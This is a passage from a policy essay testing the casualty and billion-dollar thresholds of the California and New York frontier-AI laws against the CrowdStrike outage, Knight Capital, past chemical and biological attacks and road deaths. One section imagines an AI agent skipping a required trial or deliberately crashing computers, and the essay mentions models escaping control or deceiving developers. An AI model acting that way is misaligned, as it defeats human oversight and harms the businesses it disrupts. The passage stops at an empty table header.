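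The exclusion matters for this outage because CrowdStrike's shares fell 32% in 11 days, a loss Reuters valued at $25 billion. Including that loss would have put the outage at 25 times the threshold from the share price alone. It would also have counted some losses twice, since investors were partly guessing what CrowdStrike would have to pay its customers.

Repair costs fall between damaged objects and lost sales. A computer that won't start is damaged in an ordinary sense, even if deleting one file fixes it, and courts often measure damage by the cost of repair. A billion dollars spread over 8.5 million machines is about $118 each. If each repair cost $100 in technicians' time, the total would be $850 million. Adding $20 per machine for a day's lost use would raise it to $1.02 billion. The $100 and $20 are invented, but they are realistic enough to show how close the total comes to the threshold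 on this reading.

| What counts as damage to or loss of property | Approximate total | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Only hardware and data that could not be recovered | Very little | No |
| Repairs, at an assumed $100 per machine | $850 million | No, but close |
| Repairs plus one day's lost use, at an assumed $20 | $1.02 billion | Barely |
| Lost business and extra costs, for the Fortune 500 only | $5.4 billion | Yes |

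A court would probably count repair costs more readily than lost sales. If only repairs count, nobody can say with confidence whether the outage caused more than a billion dollars in damage.

### Two years of arguing over the bill

Lawsuits over the outage show how long it can take to settle even one company's losses. Homesite, one of United Airlines' insurers, asked a federal court to rule that it owed the airline nothing (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). In return, United sued Homesite, whose share is only $5 million, and said that every other insurer in the same group of policies had paid (Insurance Business, 2026, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*).

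United and the insurer Homesite disagree about what counts as a loss. As View from the Wing's *United Wants Insurance To Reimburse Miles And Vouchers From CrowdStrike Outage* explains, United includes the travel vouchers and frequent-flyer miles it gave stranded passengers, while Homesite objects that no law required the airline to provide what United itself called "gestures of goodwill". Homesite also wants to subtract any money United recovered from CrowdStrike before calculating the loss.

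Similar questions would arise under SB 53 if lost business counted. Suppose an outage cost companies $1.1 billion and the supplier at fault refunded $200 million. The harm would exceed the billion-dollar threshold only if the refund weren't subtracted. The definition doesn't specify whether to subtract it, but the gross figure seems better because a refund moves a loss from the customer to the supplier without undoing it.

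Delta's case is larger and was also unresolved when Reuters reported on it in January 2026. The airline sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, and in May 2025 a state judge let it pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence and computer trespass. But a federal judge dismissed a suit by passengers in June 2025, and Curley (2026), in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, reported that one passenger had asked the Supreme Court to take up his case. Parametrix's estimate does not include passengers' own expenses.

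If an AI incident were reportable only because its losses exceeded a billion dollars, even California's 15-day deadline could pass long before anyone had a reliable total.

### If an AI agent had shipped the same file

Suppose an agent running on a frontier model had written and released the faulty file, and the losses passed a billion dollars. Whether the outage counted as an AI catastrophe would depend on how the agent came to release the file.

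| How the agent released the file | Does it fit a listed pathway? |
|---|---|
| An engineer reviewed the file and approved it | No |
| The agent had permission to release files alone and missed the error | Probably not |
| The agent skipped a required trial on a small group | Arguably, as evading control |
| The agent crashed the computers on purpose, with nobody supervising it | Yes, as a cyberattack |

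The second row most closely matches the real event, in which CrowdStrike's staff followed the company's process and its checking tool passed the file. An agent that did the same would have made a mistake within its authority, which is neither evading control nor, in ordinary usage, a cyberattack.

The word "attack" normally implies hostility, though one could argue that a cyberattack is any unauthorised act that disables someone else's computer, whatever the motive. Delta's trespass claim relies partly on similar reasoning. The airline says it had turned off automatic updates and CrowdStrike changed its computers anyway. But trespass is not one of the four crimes in SB 53, and a court that treated every unwanted update as an attack would bring a large part of the software industry's ordinary errors into the definition.

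SB 1047 might have covered more. Its clause on other grave harms to public safety could arguably have included an outage that cut off emergency lines and hospital records, even if the agent had meant no harm. Its dollar threshold for cyberattacks also referred to "damage" rather than "property damage", which makes lost business easier to include.

### Knight Capital and SB 1047's lower figure

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, the new instructions accidentally activated an old function that bought and sold shares without stopping. The system sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator, later put the loss at more than $460 million.

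Both totals are just below SB 1047's $500 million threshold and less than half of the current one. But $440 million is about $600 million in 2024 prices, so the same accident would have exceeded SB 1047's threshold if it had happened while the Legislature was debating the bill. The objections to counting the hypothetical trading error under SB 53 would apply here too.

Knight's loss was less than a tenth of Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, but it did far more damage to the firm involved. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year. The six airlines in Parametrix's estimate lost $860 million between them, less than half a percent of their annual revenue. Under a threshold based on total losses, the outage is much the worse event. That is right for society as a whole, but total losses are a poor guide to whether the victims could bear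 the cost.

The CrowdStrike outage happened while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. It is unclear whether either side made much use of it in the debate, and Governor Newsom's veto message does not mention it. Supporters could have cited the outage as proof that one software error can do more than $500 million of damage in a morning, and opponents could have replied that the error did not involve advanced AI.

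### A dollar figure needs a list of losses

For a software failure, the choice of which losses to count can matter more than the dollar threshold. The outage's total ranges from almost nothing, if a court counts only destroyed property, to more than $5 billion, if it includes lost business. Cutting the threshold from $1 billion to $500 million would make the outage qualify on repair costs alone, but it wouldn't change the result under either of those readings.

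Congress dealt with this problem in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by defining damage and loss separately. Damage includes any impairment to the availability of a computer system. Loss expressly includes the cost of restoring systems and the revenue lost when service stops. A lawyer could argue from this that California would have mentioned lost revenue if it had meant to include it.

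California and New York could adopt the federal wording in a single sentence. Outages at large cloud providers would then pass the billion-dollar threshold fairly easily, but most would still fall outside both laws, because an ordinary fault does not fit any of the pathways the laws list. Developers would have to plan for an agent that deliberately shuts down thousands of companies' computers without destroying anything, a scenario they can now argue is below the threshold.

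## Testing the casualty figure on past chemical, biological and radiological attacks

Extremist groups, governments and individual criminals have used chemical, biological and radiological weapons for decades without help from AI. Their attacks are the closest real examples of what the laws' weapons pathway describes, so they are a good test of the casualty figure. If only deaths counted, nearly all the attacks by non-state groups would fall below the figure. But both laws also count serious injuries, so the best known of these attacks, the 1995 release of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, probably meets it.

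Like the earlier table of disasters, this table counts cleanup costs as damage and leaves out lost business. Sverdlovsk and Khan Shaykhun are included for contrast. The first was an accidental release from a Soviet military laboratory, and international investigators blamed the Syrian government for the second. The figures for Sverdlovsk, Khan Shaykhun, London and Salisbury are widely reported totals.

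| Event | Deaths | Deaths plus serious injuries | Damage and cleanup | Exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979 | At least 66 | At least 66 | Unknown | Casualties |
| Oregon salmonella poisonings, 1984 | None | About 45, if every hospital admission counts | Very little | Neither |
| Matsumoto sarin attack, 1994 | 8 | About 60, if every hospital admission counts | Very little | Unclear |
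| Tokyo subway sarin attack, 1995 | 14 | About 66 | Very little | Probably casualties |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 | At most 22 | $320 million to $1 billion | Probably neither |
| London polonium poisoning, 2006 | 1 | 1 | Far below $1 billion | Neither |
| Salisbury nerve agent poisonings, 2018 | 1 | 5 | Far below $1 billion | Neither |
| Khan Shaykhun sarin attack, 2017 | More than 80 | Well over 80 | Very little | Casualties |

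The attacks in London and Salisbury, both of which the British government blamed on Russia, fell far below both figures because the attackers wanted to kill particular people. Their death tolls are therefore a poor guide to how much harm the same poisons could do to a crowd.

### How many attacks have killed more than 50 people

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists attacks by non-state groups since 1970. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) counts 353 chemical incidents in the database and gives the highest death toll for each class of chemical. Three of these tolls are above 50: 200 for unidentified chemicals, 65 for tear gas, and 60 for a class that combines nerve agents with related pesticides. At least three incidents therefore killed more than 50 people, and there may have been others, because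 the study gives only the worst incident in each class.

The total number of deaths limits how many other incidents could have killed more than fifty people. Tin, Pepper and colleagues (2021), in *Chemical Warfare Agents in Terrorist Attacks*, found 921 deaths in 347 chemical incidents from the same database. The three incidents known to have passed fifty deaths account for 325 of them. The remaining 596 deaths allow at most 11 more incidents with at least 51 deaths each, so at most 14 of the 347 incidents, or about 4%, can have met the threshold on deaths alone. The true number is probably much closer to three, since 14 would leave at most 35 deaths for the other 333 incidents.

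Even the deadliest of these incidents is a doubtful example of a chemical attack. The 200 deaths were in Uganda in March 2000, when the leaders of a religious cult murdered their followers. Some died in a church fire and others from poisoning or other means, and investigators never clearly established which chemical was responsible.

No biological or radiological attack by a non-state group killed more than 50 people between 1990 and 2020. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined 565 events from another Maryland database, which also includes plots and threats. The biological events killed 19 people in total, and the radiological and nuclear ones killed nobody. The 57 radiological events injured 50 people in total. Even if a single event had caused all of those injuries and all had been serious,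 it would have been one casualty short of the threshold.

Averages are misleading for these attacks because a few attacks can account for most of the injuries. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) reported an average of seven deaths and 51 injuries per chemical incident, which is almost exactly at the threshold. About six nerve gas attacks, out of 292 incidents, caused roughly two-thirds of the injuries.

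Those six attacks also killed an average of 224 people each, or about 1,350 in total, more than the 921 deaths that the 2021 study found for all chemical incidents. This is most likely because the 2019 study included the August 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, which the American government estimated killed as many as 1,400 people. The United States and others blame the Syrian government for that attack, so a database of non-state groups would normally leave it out. Deciding who carried out one attack can therefore more than double the deaths in the data.

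### Tokyo with and without the injured

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked three subway lines during the morning rush hour. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Voices of victims, their families and the bereaved* (2020) reports 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. A fourteenth victim died in March 2020, according to Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *オウム真理教について* ("On Aum Shinrikyo"). Deaths alone would not meet the laws' threshold, since 14 is little more than a quarter of the 51 required.

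Most of the injured had mild symptoms, so the result depends on how many of the rest were seriously hurt. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, gives 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured and 980 moderately affected. A slide lecture, *Sarin Attack in the Tokyo Subway System*, lists 53 people as seriously injured. Adding either injury count to the 12 deaths gives a total above 50, at 66 or 65.

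Other definitions of a serious injury give very different totals. The table uses the death toll given in each source, though the tolls rose as more victims died.

| Who counts as seriously injured | Total, including the dead | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14 | No |
| People still in serious condition a week later | Probably under 20 | No |
| People whom Byers lists as severely injured | 66 | Yes |
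| People in critical condition the next day | 83 | Yes |
| Everyone still in hospital the next day | About 700 | Yes |
| Everyone injured | More than 5,800 | Yes |

*Suspect Also Injured In Nerve Gas Assault*, in The Moscow Times, gave next-day figures of eight deaths, 75 people in critical condition and nearly 700 still in hospital. A week after the attack, only "a handful" of victims were still in serious condition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims*. Many who had been close to death on Monday were out of danger by the weekend. The number of serious injuries therefore depends on when they are counted as well as how "serious" is defined.

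Doctors at St. Luke's International Hospital saw 641 victims on the day of the attack. *Sarin poisoning on Tokyo subway* (Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, 1997) reports that five arrived with their heart or breathing stopped, of whom two died and three recovered completely. The hospital admitted 106 others with mild to moderate symptoms and sent the rest home after six hours. This one hospital therefore had 111 serious injuries, more than twice the fifty casualties needed, if every admission counts as serious, but only five if the count is limited to critical patients.

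The aviation definition, which counts any hospital stay of more than 48 hours, would probably put the Tokyo attack above the threshold. The attack killed 14 people, so 37 survivors would need to have stayed that long, about one in 19 of those still in hospital the next day. A court might borrow the broader test in California's workplace safety law, which treats an injury as serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests.

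A stricter test would make the result uncertain. Japan's compensation scheme for crime victims requires at least a month of treatment and three days in hospital, according to Okayama Prefecture's *犯罪被害給付制度* ("Crime victim benefit system"). But most of the Tokyo victims' symptoms reportedly disappeared within a month.

### Lasting harm is a different test

Mild poisoning may cause trouble for years, even though some people who nearly die can recover fully. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* followed 747 victims from five to 14 years after the attack. About 80% reported tired eyes and 60% to 70% reported blurred vision, and these rates did not fall over time. If lasting eye trouble counted as a serious injury, the attack would exceed the casualty figure many times over. But the victims reported their own symptoms, and those with problems were probably more likely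 to keep taking part.

Payments for disability are better evidence, because a claimant has to meet a set standard. Cult Education Institute's *9 out of 10 Aum crime victims apply for govt reliefs*, a reposted news report, says the Japanese government had paid 101 people for disabilities from eight Aum crimes. The Tokyo subway attack exceeds the threshold if it disabled at least 37 of them, which is very likely. It accounted for 6,286 of the 6,583 victims in the final police tally, also reposted by the Cult Education Institute, leaving fewer than 300 for the other seven crimes. However, the scheme pays for 14 grades of disability, according to Fukui Prefecture, and a court might not consider the mildest of them serious.

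Psychological harm could also matter. Japan Today's *Victims of 1995 Aum sarin attack struggling with PTSD, survey shows* reports that about a quarter of the victims who answered a recent survey probably still had post-traumatic stress disorder 30 years after the attack. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", but two of its reporting triggers say "bodily injury". A lawyer could argue that the Legislature left "bodily" out of the definition on purpose to include mental illness, though loose drafting is the more likely explanation.

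The Tokyo attack probably exceeds the current figure of 50, but not by much. If a court rejected 16 of the 54 severe injuries Byers counted, the total would fall to 50 and no longer exceed it. New York's original figure of 100 would have excluded the attack by both Byers' count and the count of critical patients, so lowering it to 50 probably brought in the attack that people most often cite as a warning about chemical terrorism.

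The single-incident rule should not change this result. One group carried out the attack in one morning under a single plan, so a court would have little reason to divide it by subway line, which could put each part below the threshold.

### Matsumoto and Oregon

Nine months before the Tokyo attack, Aum released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto. Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues (1995), in *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan*, reported about 600 people poisoned, 58 admitted to hospital and seven dead. An eighth victim died in 2008. The attack exceeds the casualty figure if every admission was for a serious injury, but eight mild cases among the 58 could bring the count down to 50. Kanagawa Prefectural Police count only about 140 injured, so even the total number of victims varies by source.

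The late deaths in both Japanese attacks show an advantage of counting the injured. If a victim seriously hurt in 1994 dies of the injury in 2008, the death toll rises but the combined total of deaths and serious injuries stays the same. A law that counted only deaths would need a rule on how long to wait before closing the count.

A combined total also depends less on the quality of medical care. In Tokyo the hospitals happened to be well staffed when the attack began, and a doctor in Matsumoto who had treated the earlier victims saw the news and told his colleagues which antidote to use. Good care saved lives, but it did not make the attack less dangerous.

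Even when serious injuries count, not every attack with many victims meets the threshold. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately infected diners with salmonella. The attack made 751 people ill, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a paper on emergency planning that also reviews earlier attacks. Nobody died, and about 45 people were hospitalized, about six short of the number needed even if every admission counts as a serious injury. Excluding this attack seems right for a law about catastrophes, since most of the victims were ill for about a week and recovered at home.

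### The anthrax letters and the billion dollars

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) reports that five people died and 17 fell ill. Even if all 17 illnesses were serious, the total of 22 is less than half the number the laws require, so the attacks could qualify only on the dollar figure.

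The estimates of the cost differ widely:

| What is counted | Estimate | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Decontamination, from a Concordia University study | $320 million | No |
| Cleanup, from the FBI | $1 billion | No, but only just |
| Postal Service's forecast for treatment, testing, cleanup and protective measures | $1.26 billion | Yes |
| The same, plus the Postal Service's expected loss of revenue | $3.26 billion | Yes |

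The FBI's estimate for the anthrax attacks, reported in Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011), falls just short of a billion dollars, but a round number shouldn't decide so close a case. Concordia's researchers used government audit material and counted only the cost of checking and cleaning buildings. Their estimate is probably the better guide to property damage, since the FBI's total may include other expenses.

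Most of the Postal Service's costs are even harder to count as damage. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the Postal Service expected to spend $1.2 billion on measures to protect workers and, eventually, the public. That money was meant to prevent another attack rather than repair the effects of this one. The $2 billion in lost revenue raises the same question as the airlines' lost sales in the CrowdStrike outage.

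Early forecasts can also be badly wrong. In February 2002 the Postal Service expected treatment, testing and cleanup for all its facilities to cost about $60 million. Cleaning just the Brentwood mail centre in Washington eventually cost $130 million and took more than two years.

So on the most defensible count, the letters exceed neither figure. A repeat today might exceed the dollar figure, because American prices have risen by more than 80% since 2001. At today's prices, the FBI's estimate would be about $1.8 billion, though Concordia's would still be below $600 million.

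SB 53's dollar threshold covers weapons, unlike SB 1047's. This matters most for attacks that contaminate a large area but kill few people, as a radiological attack on a business district easily could.

### What the low tolls imply

One could conclude that the casualty figure is too high. Non-state groups have carried out hundreds of chemical attacks since 1970, and at most about one in 25 killed more than 50 people. Counting serious injuries as well would add the Tokyo attack, perhaps Matsumoto and probably some others, but nobody can say how many because the databases don't grade injuries by severity. A developer that planned only for attacks that meet the threshold would ignore nearly every past attack of this kind.

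However, the laws concern risk as assessed before an event, and a death toll shows only how one attempt turned out. Anyone assessing a possible nerve agent attack on a crowded subway in early 1995 should have foreseen more than 50 casualties, even though only 14 people eventually died. The past attackers also had no AI to help them. The weapons pathway is meant to address what could happen if a model gave such people expert help, so past death tolls may understate the risk.

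Suppose 1% of attacks exceed the figure, which is close to the three known cases in 353. If a model doubled the number of attacks without making them deadlier, the number of large ones would double too. If it left the number of attacks unchanged but raised the share that exceed the figure to 5%, there would be five times as many large ones. Past attacks give a rough starting point for this estimate, but a developer has to test a model to learn how much it would change the number of attacks or the share that exceed the figure.

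The low tolls are therefore a weak objection to using the figure as a trigger for planning, but a much stronger one to using it for reporting. Suppose a man with an ordinary account uses a model's help to carry out an attack that kills eight people and seriously injures 20. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, and the model has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer, so none of the reporting triggers that start at a single injury applies. The remaining trigger depends on the severity threshold, and 28 casualties are probably too few to meet it.

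In both California and New York, the developer would have no clear duty under these laws to tell the state what its model had contributed. Police might not find out from the attacker's computer, and other developers could miss a warning about their own models. A duty to report any death or serious injury from a weapon that a model helped to make would close this gap. It would rarely apply, since Castro-Delgado and colleagues found only three to five chemical incidents a year worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

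## Weighing the objection that the figures capture ordinary accidents

Terrorists have rarely killed 50 people with a chemical or biological weapon, but a widely used technology can kill that many in a day without anyone calling it a catastrophe. Some critics of the AI bills argued for similar reasons that the figures are too small. More of them argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be held responsible for what other people do with it, or that other manufacturers face no comparable rules.

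The argument about size fails against the current laws, mainly because those laws count only single incidents. The argument about misuse was a serious objection to SB 1047, but it is a much weaker objection to a duty to write a plan.

### What the critics objected to

The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* makes the clearest case against a specific figure. The think tank published it in 2024, just after the state Senate passed SB 1047. It argues that the bill's $500 million threshold was lower than it looked because cyberattacks on that scale are "not unheard of". In 2000 a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy used a simple attack to take down popular websites, including Yahoo, eBay and Amazon. Estimates of the damage range from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, and the highest includes lost business.

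Another version of the argument, from the same debate, used the FBI's cybercrime statistics. Victims reported losses of about $12.5 billion for 2023. If 5% of the criminals had used the best openly available model, $625 million of the losses would have been attributed to it, even if they would have stolen just as much without it. The FBI's total for 2024 was $16.6 billion, and 7% of that is more than a billion dollars. On this view, any popular model would soon pass a billion dollars because criminals use popular tools.

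Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also cited the $500 million figure in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). But he objected that no builder of AI models could ensure that nobody would use one to cause that much damage. Raising the figure to $5 billion would not have answered that objection.

The trade groups mostly objected to holding developers responsible for misuse. Hedger (2025) wrote *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* to Governor Hochul for NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. He compared an AI developer to a car manufacturer whose customer speeds, and to a software company whose word processor a criminal uses to write a fraudulent letter. Ten business groups made the same point about California's bill in SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), arguing that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. The Computer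 & Communications Industry Association took this position on both bills, in its *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) and in a statement on the RAISE Act the next year.

Few of these critics disputed the size of the harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained to Senator Wiener about an "arbitrary and shifting threshold", referring to the computing power and the $100 million training cost that brought a model under SB 1047. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) corrects four widespread claims about the bill, none of them about the harm figures.

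Opposition to SB 53 was quieter, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and the criticism of its thresholds in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concerns computing power and revenue. In Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association is quoted calling the bill "untethered to measurable standards", but he does not object to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in the quoted remarks.

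Some opponents of SB 1047 argued almost the opposite of the claim that the harms are ordinary. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that nobody had ever misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. According to SC Media, eight members of Congress complained that the bill addressed hypothetical disasters instead of deepfakes and misinformation. It is hard to argue both that the casualty threshold is too remote to matter and that it covers everyday accidents.

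### Road deaths and the single-incident rule

Road traffic is the best example for anyone who thinks the figures are small. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that just over 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or 51 about every eleven and a half hours. Its early estimates for 2025 were somewhat lower. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide total at about 1.19 million a year, or 51 deaths about every 23 minutes.

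NHTSA estimated the economic cost of American road crashes in 2019 at $340 billion. That is about $930 million a day, close to the billion-dollar figure, though it includes medical care, lost work and traffic delays as well as damaged property.

People tolerate deaths from car accidents because cars are so useful, and they could come to tolerate deaths from AI for the same reason. Suppose hospitals use a model that prevents 10,000 deaths a year and causes 60 through occasional errors. The model would exceed the fifty-death threshold if the deaths it caused were added up under the law, even though withdrawing it would lead to thousands more deaths.

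California and New York don't add up deaths from separate incidents. Those 60 patients would die in separate incidents, as road victims do, and honest medical errors don't fit any of the listed pathways. The same rules exclude the losses in the cybercrime statistics, since a year of thefts by thousands of criminals is not one incident, and the criminals, not the model, direct them. MafiaBoy's attack would not qualify because a human directed it, and the $1.2 billion estimate depends on lost business that may not count as property.

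Two defects in cars show how much the single-incident rule leaves out:

- **General Motors' ignition switch.** The switch could slip out of position while a car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars for the defect in 2014, roughly a decade after some of its engineers first learned of trouble with the switch. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.
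- **Takata's airbags.** The chemical that inflated them could deteriorate in heat and humidity, then explode and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA has confirmed at least 28 deaths in the United States since 2009, and the American recalls cover about 67 million inflators.

GM's defect killed more than twice as many people as the threshold requires, but in many separate crashes over several years, so an equivalent fault in an AI model would probably not count. The rule that excludes ordinary accidents therefore also excludes a defect that a company could have fixed years earlier, which gives safety advocates more reason to object than the industry has.

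No road crash in the United States appears to have killed more than 50 people. The deadliest was probably at Chualar, California, in 1963, when a freight train hit a makeshift bus carrying farmworkers and killed 32 of them. A school bus that fell from a freeway ramp in Martinez, California, in 1976 killed 29. In 1988 a drunk driver hit a church bus near Carrollton, Kentucky, and 27 people on the bus died in the fire that followed.

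Counting serious injuries brings two of these crashes close to the threshold. Another 25 people were hurt at Chualar, so that crash would reach 51 casualties if 19 of them were seriously injured. Carrollton would reach 51 if 24 of its 34 injured were. Even on a generous count, American road crashes have reached the threshold only a few times in more than 60 years, during which well over two million people died on the country's roads.

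Crashes this large do happen elsewhere. A bus that fell from a bridge in Guatemala City in February 2025 killed more than 50 people, and a fuel tanker fire in Pakistan in 2017 killed more than 200. Plane crashes exceed 50 deaths more often, as the earlier comparison of disasters showed. Even in transport, though, an accident this large is far from ordinary.

### Do fifty deaths at once count for more?

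The single-incident rule is a good reply to the comparison with road deaths only if 51 deaths in one event should be treated differently from 51 in separate events. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, does treat them differently, and its threshold is almost the same.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit is meant for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant. An operator below the limit still has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Nothing suggests that California's legislators borrowed the number, and the British criterion counts only deaths.

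A plant exactly at the limit, with one accident killing 50 people every 5,000 years on average, would cause 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. The regulator's limit for any member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If 1,000 neighbours each faced that risk and any deaths happened separately, the average would be 0.1 deaths a year. In this example, the British limits would therefore permit ten times as many deaths when people die separately as when they die in one accident.

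Fifty casualties in one event can do more harm than fifty spread across separate accidents. Fifty badly injured people arriving together can overwhelm a hospital, so some may die who would have survived on a quieter day. A village that loses 50 residents in an afternoon may also lose its doctor, its teachers and the relatives who would have looked after the orphans.

A large accident can also be a warning. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is a poor measure of an accident's effect on society, because that effect depends heavily on what the accident signals about further trouble. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody but had enormous consequences for the nuclear industry. A disaster caused by an AI model would be an especially strong signal, because the developer may be running thousands of copies of the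 same model.

The main argument against this aversion to large accidents is that each victim loses just as much in a small one. A government that spends more to prevent a death in a large accident than a death in a small one will save fewer people with the same budget. There is also some evidence that the public doesn't want this extra spending. The economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes reported in 1995 that people would pay more for safety on the London Underground than on the roads, but that this was because they had less control there, not because an Underground accident might kill many people at once.

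Aversion to large accidents can conflict with fairness too, as the decision theorist Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980. Suppose a town of 100 people has to choose between a 1% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one named resident. The expected toll is one death in both cases. Someone who wants above all to avoid mass deaths should sacrifice the resident, but many people would think it fairer to share the risk.

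Companies can also meet limits like Britain's without reducing the total risk. A plant with a 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people exceeds the limit. If its owner splits it into two plants with a 1 in 8,000 chance each, both are within the limit, though the town next door is no safer. The same could happen with AI if a regulator assessed each model separately and a company released many similar ones.

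People who accept some aversion also have to decide how strong it should be. Safety engineers often express a limit as

F(N) = k / N^a

where F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, k sets the overall strictness and a sets the aversion to large accidents. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare, so expected deaths stay roughly the same at each scale. If a is 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare. The next table extends Britain's single published point in both ways.

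| People killed | Highest frequency a year if a = 1 | Highest frequency a year if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

The Netherlands has used the steeper slope in its guidelines for hazardous sites, so even experienced regulators disagree about this.

A planning duty makes sense even if a death in a crowd matters exactly as much as a death on a quiet road. The better reason for treating single large events separately is that they are too rare to learn from by experience. With 39,000 road deaths a year, engineers and insurers can see what is going wrong and measure whether a new seat belt helps. That process can be painfully slow, as the GM case shows, but it works because there are so many crashes to study. An accident with a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in a given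 year leaves no such record, so developers have to think about it in advance or they will learn about it only after people have been harmed.

The British approach has a clear advantage over the American laws because it combines severity with a probability, whereas neither state put a number on a "material" risk. If each of 20 frontier models posed exactly the risk in the British criterion, such an accident would happen about once every 250 years. A developer could reasonably argue that a smaller risk is not material, and officials would at least have a number to dispute.

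### Motors, word processors and AI models

Ng's comparison with an electric motor is the best-known version of the misuse argument. In an essay for TIME, he pointed out that the same motor can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He concluded that lawmakers should regulate the blender rather than the motor, since the motor's maker can't know where it will end up. He had warned in the earlier piece that makers who had to pay for every bomb would shut down or build motors too small to be useful.

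This is a good argument against making developers pay for everything users do. It applies most strongly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. People have removed the safeguards from such models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, according to Brookings, and a developer can't recall a copy from a stranger's computer.

The comparison with a car maker is weaker for a model that a company runs on its own servers. The company receives every request and can refuse some, so it is more like a pharmacist. American law gives drug suppliers duties concerning misuse. Distributors must report suspicious orders of controlled drugs to the federal government. In 2022, three of the largest distributors and Johnson & Johnson finalised settlements worth up to $26 billion over their alleged part in the opioid crisis, without admitting wrongdoing. Gun makers have broad protection from lawsuits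 over criminal misuse, but Congress had to pass a law in 2005 to give it to them.

The comparison also doesn't fit most of SB 53's definition. Two of the three pathways cover what a model does by itself, which is less like a driver speeding than like a car leaving the garage on its own and running people over. The manufacturer couldn't reasonably blame the owner for that. The weapons pathway does cover misuse by other people, but only when the model gives expert-level help, such as correcting a criminal's chemistry, which a word processor can't do.

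The misuse argument was stronger against SB 1047, which also covered human hackers who got precise instructions from a model, but critics often overstated what the bill required of developers. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead California's working group, said coders would have to "predict every possible use" of a model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the bill covered only specific grave harms, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks, and required only reasonable safeguards against them. Ng's claim that nobody could "ensure" safety also overstated the requirement, since the bill then required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty.

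SB 53 goes further in the critics' direction. According to the California Senate press release from Wiener's office, it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. A developer whose model helps a terrorist can therefore comply fully if it assessed the risk honestly, published its plan and followed it. A motor maker would have much less reason to object if it only had to write down how it would keep its largest motors out of bombs.

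Ng also told senators, in *Andrew Ng Statement*, that regulating models by the computing power used to train them made as much sense as regulating motors by horsepower, because a small motor can also go into a dangerous device. That is a reasonable criticism of the 10^26 threshold for frontier models. If anything, it favours the severity threshold, which focuses on possible harm instead of computing power.

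Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that applying SB 1047's safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry "seems like overkill". It would be, but SB 53 covers only frontier models, and a frontier model that can write poetry may also be able to help someone make a nerve agent.

### What other manufacturers have to do

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that regulation of technology companies at the developer level was "effectively non-existent", since rules normally apply once a product reaches consumers. That is a fair description of how most software is regulated, but not of cars, aircraft or medicines, whose makers have duties that apply to harms much smaller than 50 deaths.

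| Product | Before sale | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
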